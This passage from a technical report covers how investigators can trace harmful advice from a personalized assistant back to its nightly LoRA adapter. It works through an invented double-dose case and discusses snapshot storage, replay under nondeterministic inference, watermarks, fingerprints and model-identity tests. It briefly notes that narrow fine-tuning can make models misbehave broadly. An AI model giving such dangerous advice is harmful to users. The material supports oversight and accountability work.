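32 × [8 × (4,096 + 4,096) + 8 × (4,096 + 1,024)] = 3,407,872 weights

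An adapter with 3.4 million parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up about 6.8 megabytes. For 10 million users, that is 68 terabytes a night, or about 12 petabytes over 180 nights. With square matrices, the totals would be 84 terabytes and 15 petabytes. Saving a full 16-gigabyte copy of each user's model would take 160 petabytes every night, so snapshots are practical only because the adapter is kept separate.

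At an assumed price of 2 cents per gigabyte per month, storing 12 petabytes would cost about $245,000 a month, or 2.5 cents per user. The nightly safety questions in the earlier estimate cost roughly the same amount in a single night. A provider that can afford to retrain and test every adapter would have trouble arguing that storing them is too expensive.

Still, there are cheaper options.

| What the provider keeps | Storage for six months | Main weakness |
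| --- | --- | --- |
| Every adapter | 12 petabytes | Keeps a detailed trace of every user |
| One full adapter every 30 nights, and the differences in between | 3.4 petabytes, if a difference takes a quarter of the space | One damaged file can make up to a month of adapters unrecoverable |
| Training data, settings and seeds | 36 terabytes, if each user adds 20 kilobytes of text a day | Keeps private conversations, and retraining may not give the same adapter |
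| Only adapters that answered a medical question | At most 340 terabytes | Misses questions that the provider did not recognize as medical |

The difference between two adapters has as many numbers as an adapter does, so storing it saves space only if most of those numbers are zero or very small and it therefore compresses well. That is plausible if each night's training continues from the previous adapter. If the provider starts again from random numbers, two adapters can have completely different weights even when they behave almost identically. The stored differences also have to be exact to the last bit, or the rebuilt adapter will not match its hash.

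Keeping the training data takes the least space, and the provider may have the conversations anyway. But if each adapter builds on the last, recreating the 180th means repeating all 180 training runs. At the speeds Tan and colleagues reported, this would take between 22 minutes and 22 hours for one user. Retraining also fails if the user has deleted one of the conversations. Even with all the data, it may not give the same adapter, so a provider should not delete its snapshots on the assumption that it will.

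Under the last option, the provider would save an adapter only when it answered a medical question. At the estimated ten such questions per user per year, that is at most 50 million adapters in six months instead of 1.8 billion. But a classifier could easily miss the remark in the medicine case. A safer rule would be to keep each night's adapter for 30 nights and after that only one a month, plus any that answered a recognized medical question. This would take about 2.7 petabytes for six months. Whichever rule the provider uses, the nightly job should not overwrite an adapter until it has confirmed that the snapshot exists.

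A system like LINEUP would nearly eliminate the storage problem. It keeps eight numbers per user, which take up 16 bytes, so saving them every night for 10 million users would take 160 megabytes a night. The system would also need to keep a record of the shared components used for each reply.

### What the AI Act requires

The EU AI Act requires logging only for high-risk systems. According to *Article 12*, a page in the European Commission's online guide to the act, these systems must be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must cover events relevant to identifying situations that may create a risk or amount to a substantial modification, monitoring the systems after sale, and helping the organizations that use them monitor their operation.

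The act lists minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in public places. These include the start and end of each use and the input that led to a match. For other systems, the article does not expressly require a provider to log which adapter was running, let alone keep a copy. A provider arguably has to log each new adapter anyway, since it might be a substantial modification. The appliedAI Institute's *Record-Keeping* similarly links the article to tracking versions of training data and giving each training run its own identifier.

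Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs* states that providers must keep the logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law, especially data protection law, provides otherwise. According to Flux Point Studios, a software vendor, organizations that use a high-risk system must also keep their logs for at least six months, and providers must keep the technical documentation for ten years. People who use a system for personal, non-professional purposes have no duty to keep logs, because the definition of a deployer in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12* excludes them.

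Six months is a short minimum for keeping entries about a model that changes gradually. In the medicine case, the adaptation took six months. If the provider deleted every entry once it reached the minimum age, the entries about the first adapters would start disappearing around the time of the injury, before anyone had a reason to look at them.

None of these duties applies yet, and they probably would not cover the assistant in the medicine case. But the amending regulation of July 2026, published on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, lets the European Commission's AI Office order a company to retain all data and documents that the office considers necessary for checking compliance with the act. This power covers most systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model, and those built into very large online platforms, whether or not they are high-risk. The provider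 in the medicine case could receive such an order if it made its own shared model, although the act places few duties on providers of ordinary assistants, so the office would have little to check. The order also could not recover an adapter that the nightly job had already overwritten.

### Keeping evidence and protecting privacy

A record good enough for an investigation contains a lot that people would not want a company to keep. In the medicine case, it includes the user's illness, prescriptions, opinions of doctors, and six months of conversations. The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, requires companies to keep no more personal data than they need, for no longer than they need it, and gives people a right to erasure.

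Deleting the conversations and keeping the adapters would not fully solve this. Li and colleagues tested whether an attacker could tell which film ratings an adapter had learned from by measuring how well the model predicted them. The attack was right 62% of the time, against 50% for guessing. After they used a quick method to remove some of the ratings from the adapter, the attack was still right 58% of the time on those ratings. Retraining without them lowered this to 53%. Private conversations might leak more or less than film ratings did under this simple attack, but an old snapshot may well reveal something about a chat the user has since deleted.

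Providers can reduce the conflict by storing the log separately from the contents. The log holds only hashes, times and identifiers, while the adapters and conversations are encrypted with a different key for each user. To erase someone's data, the provider destroys that user's key. The contents become unreadable, but the hash chain stays valid because it never included them. The provider should add a secret random number to each message before hashing it. Otherwise someone with access to the log could hash a likely sentence, such as "my medicine isn't working", and look for a match.

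Ojewale and colleagues recommend recording every access to the logs too, so that staff can't read people's records unnoticed. They warn that a company should not use logs as an excuse for surveillance.

Deletion requests are harder to handle. The GDPR has an exception for data needed for a legal claim, but the provider does not know in advance which of its 10 million users will have one, and the exception would hardly justify keeping everybody's chats indefinitely. The provider also has a conflict of interest, because erasing a user's data may destroy evidence against the provider. A reasonable compromise would be to keep data only briefly by default, automatically preserve everything relevant as soon as anyone reports an injury, and offer users a copy of their records before deleting them. This still fails people who delete their history before realizing that the advice harmed them.

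### When the weights are on the user's phone

If the adapter never leaves the phone, the provider may have no record of it. The AI Act's retention duty covers logs only "to the extent such logs are under their control", so a provider could argue that the duty does not apply to logs on a customer's device.

The phone can keep the adapters as evidence instead. At 6.8 megabytes each, 180 nightly adapters take up about 1.2 gigabytes, which would fit on most phones. Each night, the phone would send the provider only the new adapter's hash, which the provider would add to the user's chain. At 32 bytes per hash, the provider would receive 320 megabytes a night from all its users and learn almost nothing about them.

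After an injury, the user could hand over the saved adapter, and an investigator could check it against the hash that the phone sent before the dispute arose. This check would prevent the user from substituting a worse adapter and the provider from claiming that a better one had been running. The phone would also have to send a hash of each conversation, because the adapter's hash alone does not prove that the assistant gave the advice blamed for the injury.

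The arrangement depends on the phone, though. People lose phones, reset them and delete files to free up space, and a modified app could send the hash of an adapter that never ran. An encrypted backup on the provider's servers, with a key that only the user holds, would protect against loss. But the provider would again have to store the 68 terabytes a night, and if the user died from the overdose, the family might be unable to open the backup.

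## Rebuilding a personal model and rerunning the incident

If the provider in the medicine case kept the right records, an investigator can rebuild the variant that gave the advice and ask it the same question again. This test, which engineers call a replay, can show whether the variant usually recommended a double dose or did so once by chance. The result is easy to misread, though, because even a correctly rebuilt variant often produces different text.

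### The procedure

1. Preserve the records. Stop the nightly job for this user so that it can't overwrite anything, then work only on copies.
2. Load the snapshot. Find the adapter that was in service when the assistant replied, check its hash against the log, and load it onto the same version of the shared model.
3. Restore the memory, instructions and filters as they stood at that moment, along with the logged sampling settings and software version.
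4. Rerun the input. Send the whole conversation up to the user's question, and stop the system from saving anything to memory, so that one rerun can't affect the next.
5. Compare the new replies with the original.

The second step is easy to get wrong. In the example log, adapter 181 replaced adapter 180 a few hours after the bad advice. Adapter 181 was trained on that advice and might well repeat it. An investigator who loaded 181 by mistake could then seem to have reproduced the incident, when the adapter was only repeating what it had learned from it.

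### Three grades of success

| Grade | What the investigator finds | What it can settle |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Identical output | The rebuilt variant produces the original reply word for word | For a long reply, that this is almost certainly the right variant and that nobody altered the transcript |
| Same distribution | Over many reruns, the rebuilt variant gives each possible answer as often as the original would have | Whether the advice was the variant's usual answer or a rare one |
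| Same kind of behaviour | The rebuilt variant gives dangerous dose advice in other words, or in reply to similar questions | Whether the variant was dangerous, and later whether a repair worked |

Getting the same output does not show how often the variant gives that answer. If the reply is short, an identical output is also weak evidence that the rebuilt variant matches the original, since many variants could produce the words "double the dose".

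The same distribution is hard to confirm because the original variant answered this question only once. But the investigator can feed the original reply to the rebuilt variant one word at a time and read off the probability that it gives to each next word:

P(reply) = p(w₁) × p(w₂ | w₁) × p(w₃ | w₁, w₂) × …

If the rebuilt variant gives practically no chance to a word that the original wrote, some part of the rebuild is probably wrong. The investigator can run the same check on the user's other conversations from that day. Small differences in the probabilities are normal. *Detent* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports that when a training program recomputed these probabilities for text that the same model had written, only 1.0% to 47.7% of them matched to the last bit.

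For most safety questions, a rerun only needs to reproduce the same kind of behaviour. A provider deciding whether to withdraw an adapter needs to know whether it gives dangerous advice, and the exact wording hardly matters.

### Why the same model can give different text

A recorded seed lets an investigator repeat an assistant's random choices of words. An engineer can also turn the randomness off, so the program always takes the highest-scoring word. Even then, the same weights and input often give different text on an ordinary server.

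The reason is rounding. Computers store these numbers with a limited number of digits and round after every addition, so the order of additions can change the total. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4:

(1,000 + 4) + 4 = 1,000 + 4 = 1,000

1,000 + (4 + 4) = 1,000 + 8 = 1,010

In the first line, each 4 disappears in the rounding. In the second, the two fours together are just large enough to count.

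A language model adds up very long lists of numbers, which a graphics processor splits into parts and processes at the same time. The fastest split depends on how many requests the server is handling together, and different splits can round the sums differently. A user's reply can therefore depend slightly on how busy the server was, even though nobody else's text enters the calculation. The rounding usually doesn't change the words, but like a small change in weights, it can change which of two almost equally likely words the model picks, and the reply then continues differently.

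Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025, measured the effect. The researchers asked a large open model, Qwen3-235B, to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times with random sampling turned off, and got 80 different responses. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

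Their remedy, batch-invariant computation, adds up each request's numbers in the same order no matter how many requests share the batch. With it, all 1,000 texts were identical, but the computation was slower. In a separate test on a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds with the standard software, 55 with the first batch-invariant version and 42 with an improved one.

### Adapters add variation of their own

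Running an adapter can involve sums whose order depends on which part of the processor finishes first, although Thinking Machines Lab wrote that running a language model normally involves none. *Reproducible LoRA Inference Through Deterministic Split-K Reduction* (Balusamy and Mohan, 2026) reports such sums in vLLM, a widely used program for running models. An adapter's matrix A is so narrow that most of the processor would sit idle if the sums were not split, so vLLM split each one into parts and added the results in whatever order they arrived.

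Balusamy and Mohan gave three small models with adapters the same maths problems ten times each, one request at a time and with randomness off. In 17.3% of comparisons, a later reply differed from the first. They traced one change to a single number that differed by about 0.0000001 between two runs, so it was rounded up in one and down in the other. This changed the 36th token from "There" to "Each" and the final answer from 7, which was correct, to 8.

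Of the 467 replies that differed, only 84 went from right to wrong or the reverse. When an adapted model judged whether comments were toxic, its stated probability changed in 81% of comparisons, but its yes-or-no decision changed in only 7 of 9,000. So an investigator who can't reproduce the exact text may still be able to reproduce the behaviour, unless the original decision was borderline.

Balusamy and Mohan then wrote a version that adds the parts in a fixed order. It took 1.0% to 2.6% longer. Repeated replies always matched when the batch size stayed the same, but about 39% still differed when it changed.

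### Repeatable servers in 2026

The software has improved since 2025, but an investigator still can't assume that a server will produce the same output from the same input. vLLM's *Batch Invariance* describes a mode that covers both the shared model and the adapters, but the mode is still in beta and an operator has to switch it on.

*Vosti* (Qin, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested this mode in vLLM and a similar one in SGLang, a rival program. The tests varied the batch size, how the server split the prompt, and how it reused earlier calculations. On Llama-3.1-8B, vLLM's mode matched to the last bit every time, and SGLang's did with one of two settings. On Gemma3-4B, both modes produced mismatches in every kind of test. Qin and colleagues also built their own server, which matched in all 5,488 comparisons and comes with a computer-checked proof of repeatability. The proof is valuable because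 tests can show agreement only in the cases tested.

Slower processing is becoming less of an obstacle to making a model's output repeatable. With Xin and colleagues' system, each word-piece took 1.04 to 1.17 times as long as on a standard server, compared with 1.67 to 10.3 times for the existing repeatable modes. A provider could also make only some requests repeatable. This used to work badly because a single such request could force the whole batch onto slower code and cut its output by 56%, according to *LLM-42* (2026). *BlockLock* (2026) describes a way to make chosen requests repeatable without special code for each operation. A provider could use something like it for questions it recognizes as medical.

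Personal adapters make all this harder, because nearly every request in a batch needs a different one. *LoRazor* (2026) reports that, on a model with 3 billion weights, each step took 21.9 milliseconds when a batch of 256 requests used 8 adapters and 48.8 milliseconds when it used 128. These figures measure only speed. It is unclear how repeatable replies are in such a mixed batch, since Balusamy and Mohan tested one adapter at a time.

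To reproduce an incident's output exactly, a provider must already have been running the repeatable mode when the incident happened. If the provider switches it on afterwards, the reruns will match one another but may all differ from the original, because adding numbers in a different order can change the rounding. *Stateful Worlds, Stateless Elasticity* (2026) tested models that generate interactive video worlds and found that replays matched exactly on processors of the same design but diverged from the first block onward on another design. The provider should therefore log the processor type and keep a working copy of the old software.

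### Reruns for a reply given by chance

Suppose adapter 180 recommended the double dose only 2% of the time. One rerun would almost certainly give a safe answer. The chance of seeing the dangerous reply at least once in n independent reruns is

1 − 0.98ⁿ

For this to reach 95%, 0.98ⁿ must be no more than 0.05, so

n = ln 0.05 / ln 0.98 ≈ 148.3

and the investigator needs 149 reruns. The table gives the same calculation for other rates.

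| How often the variant gives the harmful reply | Reruns for a 95% chance of seeing it | Chance that ten reruns all look safe |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 5 | 0.1% |
| 10% | 29 | 35% |
| 2% | 149 | 82% |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 99% |

A provider that reran the question ten times and found nothing would have learned very little, because ten runs would usually miss behavior that occurs 2% of the time. Even at that rate, the behavior can still cause harm if thousands of users have such variants.

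Each rerun needs a new seed, because a fully repeatable server would give the same reply all 149 times if the seed stayed the same. At the computing price used earlier for nightly tests, generating 149 replies costs about 4 cents and generating 2,995 costs about 72 cents, so there is no financial reason to stop early. The provider should fix the number of reruns and the definition of a dangerous reply in advance, since anyone hoping for a clean result could otherwise stop after ten reruns.

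If the rebuilt variant gives 149 safe replies in a row, it probably gives the dangerous answer less than about 2% of the time, but the original reply could still have been one of those rare cases. The rebuilt variant could also be wrong, for example if it lacks a line of memory or an earlier message in which the user described the illness. If the log and its hashes establish that the assistant gave the advice, that evidence remains valid even if the replay doesn't reproduce it.

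When the dangerous reply appears, the count roughly indicates its frequency. Three dangerous replies in 149 suggest a rate of 2%, with a 95% range from about 0.4% to 6%, which is low enough to rule out the dangerous reply as the variant's usual answer.

### Retraining a lost adapter

Replay is much harder if the provider kept the conversations but not the adapter, because it then has to train the adapter again and will probably get a different result. The seed usually sets the random numbers that fill matrix A at the start and the order of the training examples. Some training methods also switch off random parts of the model at each step. Even with the same seed, rounding can change the weights slightly, and each later step builds on that change. In the medicine case, such changes could build up over about 180 training runs.

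Retraining with a different random seed or example order sometimes has little effect on a model's behaviour. *HALDETECT at ImageEval 2026 Shared Tasks* (2026) reports that adapters retrained with only the seed changed disagreed on 16 to 32 of 1,000 predictions. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) gave copies of the same base model the same safety training, with the examples in a different order. The copies were very similar in which harmful requests they tended to refuse, with a correlation of 0.984. This is encouraging because a retrained adapter also starts from the same shared model.

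But the copies agreed less on individual answers, which are what an investigator cares about. If one copy complied with a request at least nine times in ten, the other did so only 75% of the time. Rare faults may vary even more between copies. Fine-tuning a model on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, can make it behave badly on unrelated subjects. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found that this happened consistently across seeds in only 2 of 12 open models.

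Recording the seed helps but is not enough to rebuild the same model. Chang and colleagues also repeated the original training of a base model twice from the same seed. After safety training, the resulting models resembled one another only slightly more than models from different seeds did. Training a whole model takes far more steps than training an adapter, so adapters should drift less in each run.

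Exact retraining is possible if engineers control every source of variation. PyTorch, a common program for training models, has a deterministic mode, but its guarantee of identical results covers only one release on one platform, according to *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026). *Bit-Identical Medical Deep Learning via Structured Orthogonal Initialization* (2026) describes small medical models whose weights had the same hash after separate training runs on the same hardware. Replacing one operation that gave varying results in a baseline model added about 1% to its training time, compared with 20% to 30% for PyTorch's general deterministic setting.

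In *OPEN-1B*, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 1.6 billion weights so that anyone can check any single training step on hardware from different makers. They fixed the order of every sum and of the training data, and computed each random number directly from the seed and that number's position, so an auditor who repeats a step should get exactly the same bits. Training took about five times as much compute as ordinary optimized training.

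If the same overhead applied to personal adapters, the provider in the medicine case would need at least 3,300 more servers. Storing every adapter would cost far less, so snapshots are the better choice. *The learner who does not learn* (2026), a study of AI tutoring, provides a small example. The researchers did not fix the training seed, so nobody can repeat the training exactly, but the saved adapters reproduce every reported result.

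A provider without a snapshot should still try to rebuild the adapter. If the new adapter's hash matches the logged one, the two are identical. Otherwise, the provider can repeat the whole series of 180 runs many times with different seeds, leaving out everything said after adapter 180 went into service. At the speeds reported earlier, 50 such series would take one server between 18 hours and 46 days.

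If 40 of the 50 new adapters recommend a double dose, this user's history and the adaptation procedure tend to produce the fault. That is arguably more useful to know than what the one lost adapter did, because other users have similar histories. If none of the 50 recommend it, the failure rate could still be as high as 6% by the rule of three, and the lost adapter could have been one of the failures.

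### Tools and web pages that have changed

So far the assistant has answered from its own weights and memory. Many assistants also search the web, read files or use other programs. Suppose the assistant recommended the double dose after finding a web page with a misprinted dose, which the site's owner has since corrected. If the rebuilt variant searches again, it will find the correct dose and may give a safe answer, even though every part of it matches the original variant.

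*Replayable Financial Agents* (Khatchadourian, 2026) distinguishes a live rerun, which calls the tools again, from a controlled replay, which supplies frozen responses or follows a fixed rule for tool calls. A controlled replay is better for finding out what happened, but the saved responses may not cover every call. A rerun might search for "maximum dose" when the original searched for "medicine not working", and no saved result would fit. The investigator could then use archived copies of the pages, or end that rerun and record the mismatch. Tools that act on the world, such as one that orders repeat prescriptions, need simulated versions so that the replay doesn't order more medicine.

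Some systems also save the model's replies and play them back. *PACE* (2026), a paper on permissions for AI systems that use tools, does this to check whether the surrounding software makes the same decisions again. It reports live reruns separately because they can vary. In the medicine case, playback could show whether a filter should have blocked the advice. But it would return the same dangerous reply whichever adapter was loaded, so it provides no evidence of how the variant behaves.

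Comparing only the final answers can also hide important differences. In Khatchadourian's simulated financial tasks, Claude Sonnet 4 reached the same recorded decision in all three runs on 84% of data-problem cases, but used the same sequence of tools on only 26%. In one case involving a negative trade price, all three runs ended with a decision to quarantine the record, but in only one did the model also call the tool for alerting a person. For the medicine case, an investigator would want to know whether the model checked the user's prescriptions before answering in each rerun.

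Even the agreement on decisions is less certain than it looks, because the test program recorded "quarantine" by default when it could not find a valid decision in the model's output on these tasks. The logs did not distinguish those defaults from real decisions. A replay program for medical questions could make the same mistake by recording an unreadable reply as safe.

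## Finding which part of the system caused an output

An investigator who has rerun the incident in the medicine case still has to establish identity, by showing that this user's variant wrote the disputed text and which night's adapter it was using. The investigator also has to establish cause, by showing which part of the variant made the advice likely. Identity and cause are easy to confuse, but a provider can know exactly which adapter was running without knowing whether it affected the advice.

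### Server records and signed replies

The quickest way to identify a variant is to look in the provider's log. If the log records each adapter's hash, it distinguishes any two adapters, even ones that behave identically. A log that records only names can be wrong even if nobody falsified it. In January 2026, for example, the hosting company Together AI redirected requests for one Mistral model to a different model. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues detected the switch from outside the company (*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, 2026), and the company's public changelog confirmed it.

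A provider can also sign each reply by using a secret key to compute a code from the text, the time and the adapter's hash. Anyone can check the code with the matching public key. Because forging a signature without the secret key is practically impossible, if the user's phone keeps the signed reply, the provider can't later deny sending it and the user can't change it without detection. But the provider could still have loaded one adapter and signed the hash of another. Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, makes this objection to signed receipts in general, since they come from the party whose conduct is in question.

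Trusted hardware narrows that gap. *Bilateral Protection for Private LoRA Inference with Intel TDX* (2026) describes a design in which a program in a sealed part of the server checks the hash of each shared-model file, then runs the bytes it checked without reopening the file. The program also decrypts and builds the private adapter in memory, so nobody can swap the file between the check and the reply. Users then have to trust the chip maker instead of the provider.

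Song's alternative is a cryptographic proof that a committed model produced a given reply. In one test with a model of 0.6 billion weights, making a proof took 450 seconds on a graphics processor. Checking a proof takes about 10 milliseconds. At that speed, proving all 100 million medical replies a year in the medicine case would occupy about 1,400 processors, and the provider's model is more than ten times the size of the one tested. The default settings also tolerate errors in just under half of the computation, and it is unclear whether swapping one small adapter would exceed that limit.

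### Watermarks and fingerprints

A watermark hides an identifying number in the text itself. While the model writes, the system uses a secret key to steer some of its random word choices, and a detector with the key can later read the number from the text. *WeaveMark* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2026) recovered a complete 32-bit number from 200 word-pieces 89.8% of the time. It recovered 16-bit numbers 86.0% of the time after an attack that substituted 10% of the text.

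A 32-bit number has about 4.3 billion values, so the provider in the medicine case could give every nightly adapter a unique number for about 14 months before running out. Because the provider assigns the numbers, they would distinguish adapters on the same shared model even if their replies were alike. But advice to double a dose may take only 20 word-pieces, far fewer than the 200 in these tests.

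As with the nightly checks, even a tiny error rate matters across 10 million users, because a false match rate of one in a million would still point to about ten wrong people. *Multi-use LLM Watermarking and the False Detection Problem* (2025) reports that, in two common designs, the false positive rate grows uncontrollably when there are many users or the text is short. *Every Bit, Everywhere, All at Once* (Gloaguen, Staab and colleagues, 2026) proposes giving a confidence score for each bit of the number. An investigator could then report, for example, that four bits were uncertain, leaving 16 possible adapters. The watermark also reduces users' privacy, because any output they paste elsewhere carries a number that the provider can trace.

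Other researchers put the mark in the adapter. *LoRAGuard* (2025) describes training an adapter to give preset answers to secret inputs, and Oh, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *SEAL*, hide a secret matrix among an adapter's weights. These marks help an owner prove that someone copied an adapter. They don't appear in ordinary replies, so they can't connect a reply in a screenshot to the adapter that produced it.

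*Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (2025) gives each copy of a model its own random selection of secret questions and answers. To identify a copy, the owner asks the questions and counts the matches. Each copy needs about 500 of these fingerprints on average to stay identifiable when people compare their copies to find and suppress the fingerprints. Training 500 fingerprints into each of 10 million adapters every night makes little sense, because a hash is enough to identify an unaltered file.

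### Statistical tests of which model is answering

If there is no reliable record or mark, an investigator can look for statistical differences between models. In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) compared samples from commercial services for Llama models with samples from reference models, and found that 11 of the 31 services differed from the weights Meta had released.

Later tests use other evidence. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) compares the probabilities a model gives to its first word. The same team's 2026 method uses prompts on which two words are almost tied, so a tiny change in the weights changes the answer. *API-TAIL* (TokenRhythm Technologies, 2026) counts replies that would be surprising from the advertised model. *Every Model Leaves a Trace* (Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues, 2026) trains a classifier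 on wording, layout and meaning. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) runs a finished text back through the supposed model with the original random seed and checks whether that model would have picked the same words.

Several of these results are AUC scores. An AUC is the chance that a test rates a changed model as more suspicious than an unchanged one, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect test scores 1.

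| Evidence | Source | Reported accuracy | Adapters on the same shared model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First-word probabilities | Chauvin and colleagues (2025) | AUC 0.915 over many small changes | Lightly trained LoRA adapters were hard to detect |
| Answers to near-tied prompts | Chauvin and colleagues (2026) | AUC 0.9 overall, 0.87 after one step of fine-tuning | The changes tested included LoRA |
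| 200 replies from a service | *API-TAIL* | At most 6.9% false alarms; caught 10% substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings | Tested on different models; never caught one close relative in ordinary use |
| Style of one reply | Modarres and colleagues | 81% right among eight model families (chance 12.5%), 61–72% between two Llama models (chance 50%) | Detectable differences between adapted versions of one model |
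| Text and original seed | Karvonen and colleagues | AUC above 0.999 within 300 word-pieces for a model compressed to 4-bit weights | The faults tested did not include a swapped adapter |

Chauvin and colleagues explain that LoRA is hard to detect because it changes a model's weights so little. After 256 training steps on a small model, the LoRA version had moved about 1/250 as far from the original weights as the fully fine-tuned version. They used a very low learning rate, so a personal adapter trained for six months should be easier to tell from the shared model. Successive versions of that adapter, such as 179 and 180, could still be very hard to tell apart.

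The tests that send new prompts don't work on an old reply, though they could show whether a rebuilt variant behaves like one still in service. Style tests can be used on old replies, but only to pick the source from a short list of candidates. If all 10 million users were candidates, a 1% false-match rate would produce about 100,000 false matches.

The seed-based method is the most promising for a personal model, because the investigator already has a few specific adapters to compare. Normally more than 98% of word-pieces match exactly, so a clear mismatch is informative. Short replies are still hard to attribute. Suppose adapter 180 made each of 40 word-pieces 1% more likely than adapter 179 did. The whole reply would be only 1.01⁴⁰ ≈ 1.5 times as likely under adapter 180, which is very weak evidence for one night's adapter over another's.

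### A disputed screenshot

Suppose the injured user presents a screenshot in which the assistant recommends a double dose, but the provider says its log contains no such reply. Screenshots are easy to edit, so the image proves little by itself.

If the phone kept a signed copy, checking the signature shows whether the provider sent those words. If it didn't, the provider can disclose the text and the secret random number used to make the log entry for that time. An expert can then recompute the hash and compare it with the one published that night. If the disclosed text is a referral to a pharmacist, the screenshot is probably false. If the log has no entry for that time, the user may have invented the exchange, or the logging program may have failed. The user's phone or the provider's network records might show which.

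When the log has an entry but the text is gone, the expert can hash the words in the screenshot together with the secret number and compare the result with the entry. A match is conclusive, but a mismatch is much weaker evidence because a single curly apostrophe or missing line break changes the hash completely.

A genuine reply can also mislead. The user might have asked the assistant to write a line for a bad doctor in a play, then cropped out the request. The expert therefore needs the whole conversation, even when nobody disputes that the assistant wrote the words.

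### Switching parts on and off

Once an investigator knows which variant produced the output, they can look for the cause by rerunning the question with some parts of the system removed. In this invented example, the investigator runs each combination of adapter and memory many times and keeps everything else the same.

| Adapter | Memory | Harmful replies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Off | Off | 1% |
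| On | Off | 6% |
| Off | On | 8% |
| On | On | 42% |

The adapter alone adds 5 percentage points and the memory alone adds 7. If their effects added up, the rate with both would be 13%. The other 29 points appear only when both are present. Perhaps the adapter has made the model more likely to agree with the user, and the line about avoiding clinics supplies a view to agree with.

It would therefore be accurate to report that, with this memory present, the adapter raised the rate of harmful replies from 8% to 42%, or that, with this adapter present, the memory raised it from 6% to 42%. It would be false to report that "the adapter caused it", because the same adapter without the memory gives a harmful reply in only 6% of runs. The increases of 34 and 36 points can't both be shares of the blame, because they add up to 70 points and the whole rise is only 41.

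The Shapley value, which the economist Lloyd Shapley devised for dividing the gains of cooperation, avoids this double counting. It averages a part's effect over every order in which someone could switch the parts on:

adapter's share = ½ × [(6 − 1) + (42 − 8)] = 19.5 points

memory's share = ½ × [(8 − 1) + (42 − 6)] = 21.5 points

The shares add up to 41, but the method reaches that total by splitting the 29 joint points equally, which is a fairness convention and isn't based on evidence about the model. The 2-point difference between the shares may also be due to chance, since its margin of error is about 2.2 points with 1,000 runs per combination. It therefore doesn't establish that the memory contributed more.

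The number of combinations to test doubles with each added part. Five parts, such as the adapter, memory, instructions, filter and earlier conversation, give 32 combinations. At the computing price used earlier, running each combination 1,000 times would cost about $8, so cost is no reason to test only the adapter.

Deciding what "off" means is harder. Removing the whole memory also removes the list of prescriptions, which might have prevented the mistake, so the investigator should also test removing only the line about clinics. Switching off the adapter leaves its earlier replies in the conversation, where they may still lead the model to give bad advice.

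### Several adapters at once

A system may add several adapters to one model, for example one for medicine, one for the user's language and one for the user. An investigator can test these in the same way. Aharon and colleagues tested four public adapters, none of them faulty, separately and then together on school maths problems. The unadapted Llama model got 70.7% right. It got 66.0% with only the maths adapter and 65.4% with only a general language adapter, while a medical adapter alone made no clear difference. With all four, it got 60.3%, close to what the separate effects would predict when added together.

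On a Mistral model, a maths adapter alone raised the score by 2.9 points and a general adapter alone lowered it by 13.3. Together they lowered it by 5.1 points, not the 10.4 that adding the two effects would predict. Separate tests are therefore a poor guide to how a combination will perform, whether the parts make each other worse or partly cancel out.

An adapter's name is also a poor guide to what it does. In a small search on the Llama model, the best setting for maths problems subtracted half of the maths adapter. In the medicine case, an investigator who suspected only the medical adapter because the question was medical could easily miss the cause.

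### Searching the nightly snapshots

If the adapter contributed, the investigator next looks for when it began to. Suppose there are 180 nightly snapshots of the adapter, and the fault appeared one night and stayed. The investigator first tests the snapshot from night 90. If it shows the fault, the change came on or before that night, and otherwise it came later. Each test halves the remaining nights, so finding the right one takes about 8 tests.

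Each comparison requires a batch of runs with the memory fixed at its state on the day of the incident. If the rate of harmful outputs jumped from 8% to 42%, 100 runs per snapshot would distinguish the two rates very reliably. The whole search would take about 800 runs.

Halving works badly if the fault came and went, or grew slowly, as it probably did in the medicine case. The search will still settle on one night, but that may only be when a gradual rise crossed the investigator's chosen limit. Testing all 180 snapshots 100 times each would cost about $4 in computing and would show how the fault's frequency changed over the whole period. Halving is mainly useful when people have to read the replies, since it cuts the number from 18,000 to a manageable 800. If the provider kept only one adapter a month, neither method can date the change more precisely than to within a month.

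### Which of the user's data was responsible

If the rate of dangerous advice rose sharply on night 112, the investigator would examine the chats added that day. To test whether those chats caused the rise, the investigator can retrain the adapter without them and see whether the dangerous advice becomes less common.

First, the investigator needs evidence that the recorded data produced the adapter. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes a system that saves checkpoints during fine-tuning so an auditor can later verify the training. With LoRA, the saved weights are small, but the records of signals passing through the model are as large as in full fine-tuning.

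Retraining gives different results with different random seeds. Suppose the harmful rate has a standard deviation of 5 percentage points across seeds, and removing the chats lowers it by 5 points on average. The investigator would need about 16 adapters trained with the chats and 16 trained without them to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. If each adapter requires repeating all 180 nights of training, producing all 32 would take one server about 12 hours to 29 days at the speeds reported earlier. This is feasible when investigating a serious injury, but not for testing every message in the history.

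Removing one message at a time can also give the wrong answer. If the user complained about doctors 200 times, deleting any single complaint might change nothing, even though the complaints together caused the fault. Removing all the messages about a subject or from a given week works better, but later chats will still reflect the removed ones.

Influence estimates try to avoid retraining. Up to a constant factor, they estimate how much a training example z contributed to the dangerous reply as

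gᵀH⁻¹g_z

Here g is the direction in which moving the adapter's weights would make the reply more likely, and g_z is the direction in which z pushed them. The matrix H describes how the training error curves around the final weights.

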